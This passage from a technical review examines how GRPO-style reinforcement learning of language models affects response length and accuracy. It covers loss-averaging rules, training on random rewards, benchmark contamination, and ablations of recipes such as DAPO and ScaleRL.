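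To test the effect, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on questions from MATH without a KL penalty. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Responses became longer with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, GRPO's responses kept growing, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five mathematics tests, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and accuracy was similar. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GRPO again raised accuracy and length together, and Dr. GRPO limited the growth in length.

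These runs suggest that the update rule caused some of the growth, especially late in training. Answers also grew without the division by length, so averaging wasn't the only cause. It's uncertain how much of the difference averaging explains, because Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation. That division gives more weight to hard prompts, which may need longer answers.

Liu and colleagues also used Dr. GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the harder questions from MATH, which took 27 hours on eight A100 processors. With answers limited to 3,000 tokens, the model solved 43.3% of the AIME 2024 problems and averaged 51.4% on the five tests. The base model averaged 26.5% with the prompt format used in training and 38.2% with no special format, so nearly half of the apparent gain came from recovering ability that the format had suppressed. They compared the trained model with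 other groups' models, not with a GRPO run of the same recipe, so its accuracy is not evidence that Dr. GRPO learns better than GRPO. The results do show that a model can improve substantially without very long answers.

### The lengths of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers

Liu and colleagues presented their result as a warning against treating longer responses as a sign of emerging reasoning. They also measured the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its base model to 500 MATH questions. The table gives average lengths in characters, excluding responses that reached the length limit.

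| Kind of response | Before reinforcement learning | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |
| Not in the required format | 881 | 7,870 | 8.9 times |

Correct and wrong answers grew by almost the same factor, so wrong answers remained about 1.7 times as long as correct ones. If averaging had been the main cause of the growth, wrong answers should have grown by a larger factor. The growth looks more like a general change in how the model answers than the effect of a pressure that acts mainly on wrong answers.

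The comparison is inconclusive because training changed which questions contribute to each average. The trained model solved harder questions, which raises the average length of its correct answers, and the questions it still got wrong were harder too. A fairer test would compare the lengths of correct and wrong answers to the same question before and after training.

Liu and colleagues tested whether passages of self-correction made answers more accurate. They took the questions on which DeepSeek-R1-Zero had produced such passages in at least one of eight attempts, and sampled 100 answers to each. In nearly half of the cases, answers with self-correction were no more accurate than those without. The checking may still have been useful, since a model may check more often when an attempt is going badly. Liu and colleagues note that it may also have helped the model explore during training.

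### Tests with and without wrong answers

If the pressure comes from wrong answers, training without them should remove it. *RL in Name Only?* reports a test of this on the number puzzle Countdown with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. With GRPO, correct answers became only slightly longer, while wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer. A simpler procedure that raised the probability of correct answers and lowered that of wrong ones, with equal weights, had the same effect. When the model was trained only on correct answers, the length of its correct answers hardly changed, and its wrong answers stayed about as long.

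The paper attributes the length bias to giving every token in a response the same advantage and then dividing by the response's length. The shared advantage cannot be enough to cause the bias, because a rule that divides by a fixed constant also uses it and doesn't have the bias. No run removed the division by length, so the experiment shows that training on wrong answers matters, but not that averaging is the reason. The number of wrong answers also fell during training, so later averages probably came from harder puzzles. The model trained without wrong answers solved 53.6% of the test puzzles, compared with 65.9% for the simple procedure that used both right and wrong answers.

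A failed attempt to shorten answers also suggests that penalties on long wrong answers help keep answers short. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) used a method called GFPO, sampling 16 responses per prompt and training on only the eight shortest. In two small models, outputs became longer than in ordinary training, particularly in the later stages. Nohara and colleagues suspect that the filter removed the long wrong answers, so the policy was never penalised for them.

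### Tests of the averaging rule alone

Nohara and colleagues also compared the sequence-mean with the token-mean while keeping GRPO's normalisation in both. They made one update per batch and used no KL penalty. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the sequence-mean made training unstable and left wrong answers much longer than correct ones. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had already trained to imitate long reasoning, training was stable with both rules.

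They trace the difference to how much the lengths of responses to the same prompt vary. At the start of training, the standard deviation of these lengths was 1.10 times their average in the Qwen3 model, but only 0.45 times in the distilled one. This agrees with the formula for wrong answers. If lengths follow a lognormal distribution, $\mathbb{E}[T]\,\mathbb{E}[1/T]-1$ is exactly the square of this ratio, which would be 1.21 for the Qwen3 model and 0.20 for the distilled one. For the same advantages, the pressure would then be about six times as strong in the Qwen3 model.

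Huang, Zeng and colleagues looked for a rule without either imbalance. Their method, balanced aggregation, averages over the tokens of correct and wrong answers separately:

$$\frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \ell_{i,t} \;+\; \frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \ell_{i,t}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of correct answers, and $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of tokens in correct and wrong answers. In the four-response example, the weight per token is +1/150 for A and B and −1/350 for C and D, so each kind of answer has half the total weight. All tokens within each kind count equally, so the rule doesn't favour short correct answers or long wrong ones.

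They trained two Qwen models on two sets of mathematics problems, with 16 responses per prompt and DAPO's other settings. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests and one programming test, first at the best point in training and then at the end.

| Model and training data | Sequence-mean | Token-mean | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8% → 34.5% | 36.0% → 33.6% | 36.3% → 34.2% |
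| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1% → 31.7% | 35.4% → 32.9% | 34.2% → 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5% → 44.8% | 48.8% → 43.6% | 49.3% → 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1% → 46.1% | 48.4% → 43.5% | 48.8% → 46.4% |

The token-mean declined the most from its best point in all four settings. Balanced aggregation had the highest final accuracy in three of them, but many of the gaps are below one percentage point. It led in 10 of 16 comparisons when the scores for the best of eight answers are included, which is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests.

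Huang, Zeng and colleagues expect the token-mean to work better when response lengths vary widely, and the sequence-mean when wrong answers are much longer than correct ones. Their measurements fit this explanation, since lengths varied more in the 7B model and the gap between correct and wrong answers was larger in the 1.7B model. But they compared only two models, so many other differences could explain the result. Their expectation also conflicts in part with the runs by Nohara and colleagues, in which wide variation in length occurred together with longer wrong answers under the sequence-mean. Both groups agree, though, that wide variation is a reason against using the sequence-mean.

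### Tasks where good outputs are long

In some tasks, better outputs are longer. In *Falcon Perception-HD*, Chaybouti, Dahou and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to find objects in crowded images and write out the position, size and outline of each. The reward subtracts 1 for every missed object and 0.3 for every false detection. A good output may exceed 30,000 tokens, while a less complete one may be a tenth as long. Chaybouti and colleagues argue that the sequence-mean would favour short outputs and discourage the model from reporting more objects, so they divide the loss by a fixed constant instead.

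The sequence-mean loss can favour a shorter output over a longer one with a higher reward. This is the opposite of the usual concern in mathematics, but it comes from the same formula. Suppose one output has 30,000 tokens and an advantage of 1.2, and another has 15,000 tokens and an advantage of 0.8. After division by length, the advantages are 0.000040 and 0.000053, so the shorter output has the larger one.

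The argument applies only to outputs with above-average rewards. If a short output misses many objects and has a negative advantage, the sequence mean penalises each of its tokens heavily, which discourages the model from stopping early. The net effect on length depends on how rewards and lengths are distributed in the group, so the formula alone isn't enough to show that outputs would become shorter.

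### Why GSPO can shorten answers

Removing the division by length can also make answers longer. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, found this with GSPO, which uses one probability ratio for a whole response. GSPO's objective has no visible average over tokens, but the ratio $s_i$ is a geometric mean, and its gradient contains the same factor:

$$\nabla_\theta s_i = s_i \cdot \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}).$$

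Their method, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by $T_i$, which cancels the factor.

Liu, Yin and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images as well as text, with GRPO and GSPO, changing only the loss. Responses became longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO. They attribute the shortening to clipping. GSPO drops many more tokens from the update than GRPO does, and because its upper clipping limit is wider than its lower one, it drops more wrong answers than correct ones. Correct answers then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the shorter ones.

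They argue that correct and wrong answers contribute about equally in GRPO, so the length bias is "not very significant". They don't measure this, but it agrees with the simplified model, in which the two kinds of answer have equal total weight before clipping. It is also compatible with wrong answers becoming longer, provided correct ones become shorter.

The table compares GSPO with LUSPO. Accuracy is an average over four mathematics tests for the 7B model and over AIME 2024 and 2025 for the 30B model.

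| Model | Length with GSPO | Length with LUSPO | Accuracy with GSPO | Accuracy with LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 37.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 68.0% | 80.0% |

Both methods used the same reward, so the difference in loss explains why answers were 51% longer in the smaller model and 63% longer in the larger one. But Dr. GRPO removed the same factor and got shorter answers. The results are compatible if wrong answers have a large influence in GRPO, where the factor reduces the penalty on long ones, and correct answers dominate in GSPO, where it favours short ones.

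### Telling the two causes apart

A reward that doesn't depend on length can still lengthen answers if long answers are correct more often. Liu, Yin and colleagues showed this by keeping the GSPO loss the same and changing the training problems. The image model's responses became shorter when they trained it only on ViRL39K, a set of science questions with charts and diagrams, and longer when they added the DAPO mathematics problems. They attribute the difference to the longer reasoning that the mathematics problems require.

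The opposite experiment keeps the reward fixed and changes the averaging rule. Two runs should start from the same weights and use the same prompts, advantages and clipping limits, but one divides each response's loss by its length and the other divides it by a constant chosen to give updates of similar size. Any difference in length between the runs then comes from the averaging rule, and any growth in length in the run that uses the constant needs another explanation. Researchers should also record the lengths of correct and wrong answers to each prompt separately, because opposite changes in the two may cancel out in the overall average.

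Any remaining growth in length may have causes other than the reward. In preliminary runs with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Nohara and colleagues reversed the trend in length by changing only the batch settings. Responses became shorter and test scores fell with 512 prompts per round of generation and 32 per update, whereas responses kept growing and scores remained stable when both were set to 64, so that each round had a single update. A critic with a $\lambda$ below 1 may also change length while the reward stays the same.

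Nohara and colleagues trained models with length penalties of different strengths and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate answer length. On AIME 2024, their best penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens, while the unpenalised version scored 19.5% with answers of more than 12,000 tokens. The unpenalised run used the token-mean, so dividing by each response's length did not cause the extra growth. Rewarding each answer for correctness doesn't obviously explain the growth either, at least if accuracy on the training problems also peaked at an intermediate length.

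Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was right. The most common answer's accuracy usually kept improving as answers got longer, even where the accuracy of single answers levelled off or fell. With longer reasoning, a larger share of individual answers differed from the most common one.

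## Training on random rewards

Unlike the experiments on averaging, this kind of control changes the reward and leaves the update alone. It assigns rewards by coin flip, so nothing the model learns can come from the reward.

### Why the average update is zero

Suppose a program gives each response a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the response contains. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, and every response has the same chance of each reward, so each advantage averages zero. The advantage is also independent of the response, so the average gradient without clipping is

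$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{A}\,\rho_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\big] = \mathbb{E}[\hat{A}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\rho_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\big] = 0.$$

This holds even after the ratios differ from 1, as long as each update uses responses that the program has not yet trained on. On a second pass over the same responses, the policy already depends on their rewards, so the two factors are no longer independent.

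If the policy still changes in a consistent direction, the cause must be clipping or another part of the update. The policy can also drift by chance, because each update moves it and the moves accumulate. This drift may even change the average accuracy across runs. If half of all runs rise from 50% to 70% and the other half fall to 40%, the average rises to 55%, although the updates had no preferred direction. A single run with random rewards is therefore weak evidence that the updates favour a direction.

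### Gains without information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported large gains from training on random rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, using GRPO with 16 responses per prompt, eight updates per batch, and no KL penalty or entropy bonus. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a test of 500 problems from MATH. The table gives the gains after 300 steps.

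| Reward | Responses that receive a 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| True | Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Answers that match the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Answers that match a wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all responses, by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Only the random reward carries no information. The format reward favours responses that finish with an answer, and a wrong majority answer may be close to the right one.

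Rewarding 70%, 30% or 0.1% of responses at random also produced gains of 15 to 20 points. At 0.1%, a batch of 64 prompts contains on average only one group with nonzero advantages. When no response received a reward, the model didn't change.

The gains were largely specific to Qwen models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved, but more slowly than the larger model. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse.

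Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code and predict the output without running it. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers. These answers were right 61% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the others. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. Forcing every answer to begin with a sentence saying it would use Python raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

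### Clipping as the cause

More frequent use of code can explain why accuracy rose, but not why random rewards increased the use of code. The June 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards* did not settle on a mechanism, while the February 2026 revision attributes this increase to clipping.

Let $\mu$ be the average of $\max(\hat{A}, 0)$. With random rewards, the average gradient for a token with ratio $\rho_t$ is

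$$\mu\,\nabla_\theta\,\rho_t \times \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \rho_t < 1-\epsilon, \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\epsilon \le \rho_t \le 1+\epsilon, \\ -1 & \text{if } \rho_t > 1+\epsilon. \end{cases}$$

When a token's probability has risen past the upper clipping limit, clipping removes updates that would raise it further and keeps those that would lower it. Below the lower limit, it does the opposite. Averaged over random rewards, clipping therefore pulls tokens back towards their old probabilities, even though it never reverses an individual update.

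Shao and colleagues argue that this pull favours likely tokens. As in the example from *DAPO*, an unlikely token passes the upper limit after a small rise in probability, but a likely one cannot reach it. Over many updates, this would shift probability towards what the model already tends to write.

The argument is incomplete, because clipping also pushes an unlikely token's probability up once the token falls below the lower limit. Clipping concentrates the distribution only if the downward pushes on unlikely tokens outweigh the upward ones. In the matched test by Park and colleagues, ordinary clipping lowered entropy overall, which suggests that the downward pushes are stronger.

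To test the explanation, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways: switching it off in the loss, enlarging the mini-batch to cover the whole batch, and shrinking the batch to one mini-batch. The last two leave a single update per batch, so every ratio equals 1 and clipping has no effect. In the main comparison, none of these runs reproduced the rise in code use and accuracy within 650 steps. But with other random seeds, runs with clipping switched off varied greatly, and some reached high accuracy. The runs with one update per batch remained stable, but they made only an eighth as many updates, so they had less opportunity to drift.

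Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found separate evidence of a bias in GRPO. They tested several algorithms on a choice between two actions with equal average rewards. GRPO drifted towards the action that was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE did not. Pretrained knowledge cannot explain this result. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model on random rewards. Accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and with REBEL, an algorithm that fits differences in reward by regression. With GRPO, accuracy rose under one seed and fell under another, so chance may outweigh any systematic bias in a single run.

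### Gains without clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping causes the gains. They repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same main settings and several runs per condition. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, so the model can improve on random rewards without becoming more certain.

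Their theory shows that training on random rewards can raise or lower entropy. For a choice between two tokens, random updates without clipping lower entropy on average if the likelier token has a probability below about 0.82, and raise it otherwise. At most positions in a trained model's text, the likeliest token has a probability above that threshold, which may explain the observed rise in entropy.

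They also argue that clipping is too rare to matter, because it affected at most 0.2% of tokens. For their settings, they calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the part that clipping changes. But this bound compares typical sizes, and the unclipped part averages zero, so its contributions largely cancel and their total grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ over $n$ updates. The total from a push that always had the same direction would grow in proportion to $n$, so a push 17 times smaller could catch up after about $17^2$, or 289, updates. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence against the clipping account than this bound.

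In place of clipping, Chen and colleagues point to the strength of the starting model. If $n_c$ of a group's $G$ responses are correct, true rewards would give those responses a total advantage, before normalisation, of $n_c(G-n_c)/G$. They call the amount of this that random rewards fail to deliver the damage, and calculate its average and variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\Delta) = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{4G}.$$

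With 16 responses, the average damage is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are correct. They conclude that stronger models suffer less damage and are more likely to improve.

The formula doesn't support that conclusion. The average damage equals the entire advantage that true rewards would have given, so random rewards don't reinforce correct responses on average, whatever the model's accuracy. A strong model loses less only because true rewards would have helped it less, and the damage is the same for a group with 2 correct responses as for one with 14. The variance does help explain why accuracy fluctuated less in models that started near 70% than in those that started near 50%.

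The experiments still suggest that the starting model matters. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate long reasoning, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped training. Its gradients exploded around step 150 of that run. It also improved with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker model, did not make similar gains. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder AIME problems, its accuracy fluctuated without clearly improving.

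### Memorised test problems

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the gains to contamination, meaning that the test problems were in Qwen's pretraining data. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether the models could reproduce the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
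| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered correctly 53.6% of the time when given the same fragments of MATH-500, which is strong evidence that it had memorised much of the test. Similarly, random rewards raised scores more on an older test than on a newer one. Shao and colleagues measured a gain of 10.2 points from random rewards on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3 from true rewards. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models' training data, rewards other than the true ones changed the score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points. Each AIME test has 30 problems, so small differences between their results are weak evidence.

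Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic expressions, which it could not have memorised. Accuracy rose steadily with true rewards, but random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement. They conclude that mathematical ability cannot explain the gains on MATH-500. However, the new expressions are long calculations with fractions and powers, so they differ from MATH-500 in more than novelty. The model may be weak at such calculations, and its usual methods may not help with them. A cleaner test would use new problems in the style of MATH.

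*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorisation inside the network and identifies layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall. It counts a question as leaked if the model answers it correctly only after training, but the model could also have improved on such a question for another reason, such as a better answer format.

Part of the gain may come from a low starting score, as it did when Liu and colleagues trained the same model with Dr. GRPO. Wu and colleagues found that training mostly brought the model back to the accuracy it had without Qwen's official chat template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that prompting Qwen2.5-Math-7B with meaningless placeholder text raised its accuracy by 19.4 points without any training. A model this sensitive to its prompt may improve considerably after almost any change that returns it to its usual way of answering.

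### Gains on new problems

Contamination can't explain every case, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains from random rewards on synthetic arithmetic problems. The study compared two checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from early in mid-training, a later stage with more high-quality and task-focused text. Each checkpoint generated a set of responses, and the researchers then trained both checkpoints on each set with identical random rewards, in 16 runs of 500 updates.

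| Responses from | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same responses and rewards, so the number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward cannot explain the difference. The best results are far above the averages, which shows that much depends on chance. Choosing the best run also requires a test with known answers, which brings back the information that random rewards were meant to exclude.

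In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. A checkpoint from further into mid-training started at 20.5%. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the checkpoint reached up to 68.5% across 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. Apparently the model didn't need an actual problem, but it did need a cue to start answering in a mathematical style.

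The proposed causes are compatible because they explain different steps. Clipping and chance can change the policy even when the reward carries no information. Useful habits, memorised answers and an artificially low starting score can make that change raise accuracy.

| Observation | Clipping | Contamination | Strength of the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B gains on MATH-500 | Explains it if common habits help | Explains why recall would help | Fits, but without a mechanism |
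| Some unclipped runs improve | Does not explain it | Compatible, but needs chance to move the policy | Compatible |
| Llama 3 and OLMo 2 gain little | Explains it if their habits don't help | Fits the low recall measured for Llama | Fits |
| Qwen has no reliable gain on new arithmetic | Needs a further assumption about habits | Fits | Fits if the problems are hard for the model |
| OLMo 2 gains on synthetic problems | Possible | Does not explain it | Fits, but not through the number of correct responses |

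*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, also considers the question open, since the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

### Using random rewards as a control

*Spurious Rewards* recommends training with uninformative rewards as a diagnostic. Suppose a new reward raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 20 points. If random rewards raise it as much over several seeds, the gain isn't evidence that the new reward contains useful information. Repeating the random-reward runs without clipping, again over several seeds, shows whether clipping changes the average score or the scores only vary by chance.

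True rewards raised accuracy by 29.1 points and random rewards by 21.4, but the 7.7-point difference does not measure the true reward's contribution, because the gains overlap. Adding the gains from true rewards, random rewards and the Python sentence to the starting accuracy would give 115%. With true rewards, the model may learn from the reward the same habit that it acquires by other means when rewards are random.

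In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, random rewards raised the share of answers containing code and kept it high. With true rewards, the share rose sharply and then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words.

When fair coin flips set the rewards for a group of 16 responses, all the rewards are equal in only about one group in 33,000, so nearly every prompt contributes to the update. With true rewards, prompts that the policy always or never solves contribute nothing. True rewards also push some tokens' probabilities in the same direction repeatedly, so clipping affects different tokens than it does under random rewards.

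Some effects of the update disappear on average when rewards are random. GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, which favours short correct answers and long wrong ones. Under random rewards, short and long responses are equally likely to have a positive advantage, so the two pressures on length cancel. Even if response length stays the same in a random-reward run, this division may still make wrong answers longer in the run with true rewards.

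## Complete recipes: what ablations show about the parts together

Most of the experiments so far changed one part of the update and kept the rest fixed. Developers of large models change many parts at once and add rules about data and response length that GRPO's formula doesn't contain. To find out which parts of such a recipe matter, researchers run ablations, adding or removing parts and comparing the results.

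### DAPO, one addition at a time

*DAPO* reports a cumulative ablation that starts with plain GRPO on the base model Qwen2.5-32B and adds techniques one at a time, keeping the earlier ones. Scores are averages over 32 attempts at each problem.

| Configuration | AIME 2024 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% | |
| Add overlong filtering | 36% | 6 |
| Add Clip-Higher | 38% | 2 |
| Add soft overlong punishment | 41% | 3 |
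| Add token-mean loss | 42% | 1 |
| Add dynamic sampling | 50% | 8 |

Two of the additions concern responses that run into the length limit. The program cuts such a response off before it reaches an answer and would normally penalise it, even if the reasoning was sound. Overlong filtering leaves the response out of the loss instead. Soft overlong punishment changes the reward, subtracting nothing up to 16,384 tokens and then a steadily growing amount that reaches 1 at 20,480 tokens. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5 instead of 1. DAPO's dynamic sampling replaces groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

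The last column does not give each technique's share of the 20-point gain. If $v(S)$ is the score of a recipe with the set of parts $S$, the gain listed for part $i$ is

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S),$$

where $S$ contains whatever the developers had already added. Suppose a recipe scores 30% without two parts, 32% with either one and 40% with both. Whichever part comes first gets credit for 2 points, and the other gets 8. Five parts can be added in 120 orders and form 32 different combinations, of which the table covers one order and six combinations. Averaging each part's gain over all orders would divide the total evenly, but it would take all 32 training runs.

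DAPO's length penalty and dynamic sampling interact in this way. Suppose all 16 answers in a group are correct, and one has 18,432 tokens while the others are below the limit. The long answer gets a reward of 0.5 and the others get 1, so after normalisation its advantage is −3.87, and it would be the same however small the penalty was. But dynamic sampling discards the group, because it counts correct answers and ignores the length penalty. Adding dynamic sampling last therefore also weakened the length penalty, which was already in the recipe.

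The smaller gains are also uncertain because AIME 2024 has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, and the table has a single score for each configuration. Repeated attempts at each problem reduce the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs.

Removing parts from a finished recipe doesn't show each part's share of the gain either. In *VAPO*'s ablation, the score drops from the three critic-related removals add up to 91 points, although the full recipe scored only 55 points higher than ordinary PPO.

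DeepSeek had also trained Qwen2.5-32B with its own version of GRPO and reported 47% on AIME 2024. ByteDance's developers reached 30% in their first GRPO run on the same base model and suspected that DeepSeek's report omitted critical details. The 17-point gap between these two nominally GRPO runs is nearly as large as the whole gain in the table.

A part can also affect response length more than accuracy. The token-mean loss added one point of accuracy, but the developers report that response length and entropy grew unhealthily without it. They attribute this to the sequence-mean loss, which penalised each token too little in very long responses full of gibberish and repetition. They kept the token-mean loss mainly because it made training more stable and the growth in length healthier.

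### Base and aligned models

*Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same techniques separately under shared conditions. It used Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each in a base version and an aligned version that Qwen's developers had trained further. All runs used PPO's clipped loss with no critic or KL penalty, eight responses per prompt and a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

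The three training sets each contained 5,000 mathematics problems. The easy set came from school-level problems, the medium set contained the easiest problems from the DeepMath-103k collection, and the hard set favoured that collection's most difficult problems. Many questions with true-or-false answers were removed, because a model can get these right through faulty reasoning. The paper presents results on six mathematics tests as training curves.

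Dividing by the standard deviation was harmful on easy data and made little difference on hard data. On the easy set, the policy soon answered almost everything correctly, so the standard deviation of the rewards shrank and dividing by it magnified the advantages. Liu, Liu and colleagues attribute the instability they saw to these magnified advantages.

For both base models, subtracting the group average and dividing by the batch standard deviation worked better than dividing by the group's own standard deviation. The paper attributes this to smaller gradients. The batch standard deviation is usually the larger divisor, because the batch variance is the average variance within groups plus the variance between group averages. But the change also removes GRPO's extra weight on very hard and very easy prompts, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

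They report that batch normalisation gives more stable improvement when rewards have a larger scale, which is hard to reconcile with the formulas. If every response receives one of two rewards, changing them from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 doubles both the standard deviation and each response's distance from the average. The normalised advantages therefore stay the same, so the difference must come from some other detail of the program or from chance.

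Clip-Higher helped the aligned models but not the base models. Raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 slowed the aligned models' loss of entropy and improved their accuracy. The base models' entropy hardly changed, and their accuracy sometimes fell. The aligned 4B model did best at 0.32, the highest limit tested, and the aligned 8B model at 0.28. *Tricks or Traps?* calls the trend in the smaller model a possible "scaling law", but one model tested over a narrow range is weak evidence for that.

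The result for base models appears to contradict *DAPO*, which introduced Clip-Higher on a base model. The difference may arise because *DAPO* made 16 updates from each batch of responses, whereas the settings in *Tricks or Traps?* imply one, with responses that are at most slightly out of date. Ratios then stay close to 1, and the clipping rate in the base models was only about 0.3%.

With a limit of 0.2, clipping acted mostly on connectives such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which often open a new step of reasoning, whereas at 0.28 it acted mostly on common words such as "is" and "the". MiniMax's developers had seen clipping act on similar connectives.

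The better averaging rule also depended on the model. The 8B base model learned faster and reached higher accuracy with the token-mean, especially on hard data. For the aligned 8B model, the sequence-mean was better on most of the training sets. However, the aligned models gained only about 2 points from further training, so the choice of rule could make little difference.

Overlong filtering, which removes truncated responses from the loss, improved accuracy and shortened responses with a limit of 8,000 tokens, but brought little benefit and lengthened responses with a limit of 20,000. Many of the responses truncated at the higher limit were repetitive text that never ended, while the lower limit also cut off sound reasoning. Filtering doesn't change the score of any other response, so it is another part of the update that can change response length under the same reward.

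Based on these results, Liu, Liu and colleagues built Lite PPO, which combines the token-mean with normalisation by a group average and a batch standard deviation. It resembles REINFORCE++ with a group baseline. On both base models, Lite PPO ended with higher average accuracy than GRPO and DAPO. On the 4B model, the accuracy of the other two peaked and then fell quickly.

This is good evidence that a short recipe can match a long one, but the test conditions favoured Lite PPO. Its two techniques were selected on the same models and kinds of data used in the final test. DAPO also includes Clip-Higher, which earlier experiments in the paper had shown to be unhelpful for these base models. The paper did not test Lite PPO on the aligned models, and it warns that other model families may behave differently.

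### Ceiling and speed

A technique that looks better after a short run may only be faster. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separated speed from final performance by fitting a curve to each run:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $C$ is the computation spent, $R_C$ is average accuracy on new problems from the training collection, $R_0$ is the starting accuracy, and $A$ is the ceiling that accuracy approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and a larger $B$ makes the curve steeper. For the final recipe, ScaleRL, the fitted values were $A = 0.61$, $C_{\text{mid}} = 2{,}542$ hours on one graphics processor (GPU-hours) and $B = 1.92$. On this curve, the policy makes 70% of its total gain by 4,000 GPU-hours, 90% by 8,000 and 97% by 16,000.

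The project used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with 16 responses to each of 48 prompts per update. The model had already learned from written examples of reasoning. Khatri and colleagues started with GRPO, using separate clipping limits and no KL penalty, and first changed individual parts of this recipe in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours.

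| Change to the starting recipe | Effect on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO's clipped loss | Much higher ceiling |
| 32-bit precision in the last layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Token-mean within each prompt's group | Highest ceiling of three averaging rules |
| Group, batch or no standard deviation | Little difference |
| Leaving out groups with equal rewards | Higher ceiling |
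| Dropping prompts once the policy solves 90% of attempts | Higher ceiling |
| Streaming new weights to the generating machines | Similar ceiling, reached faster |

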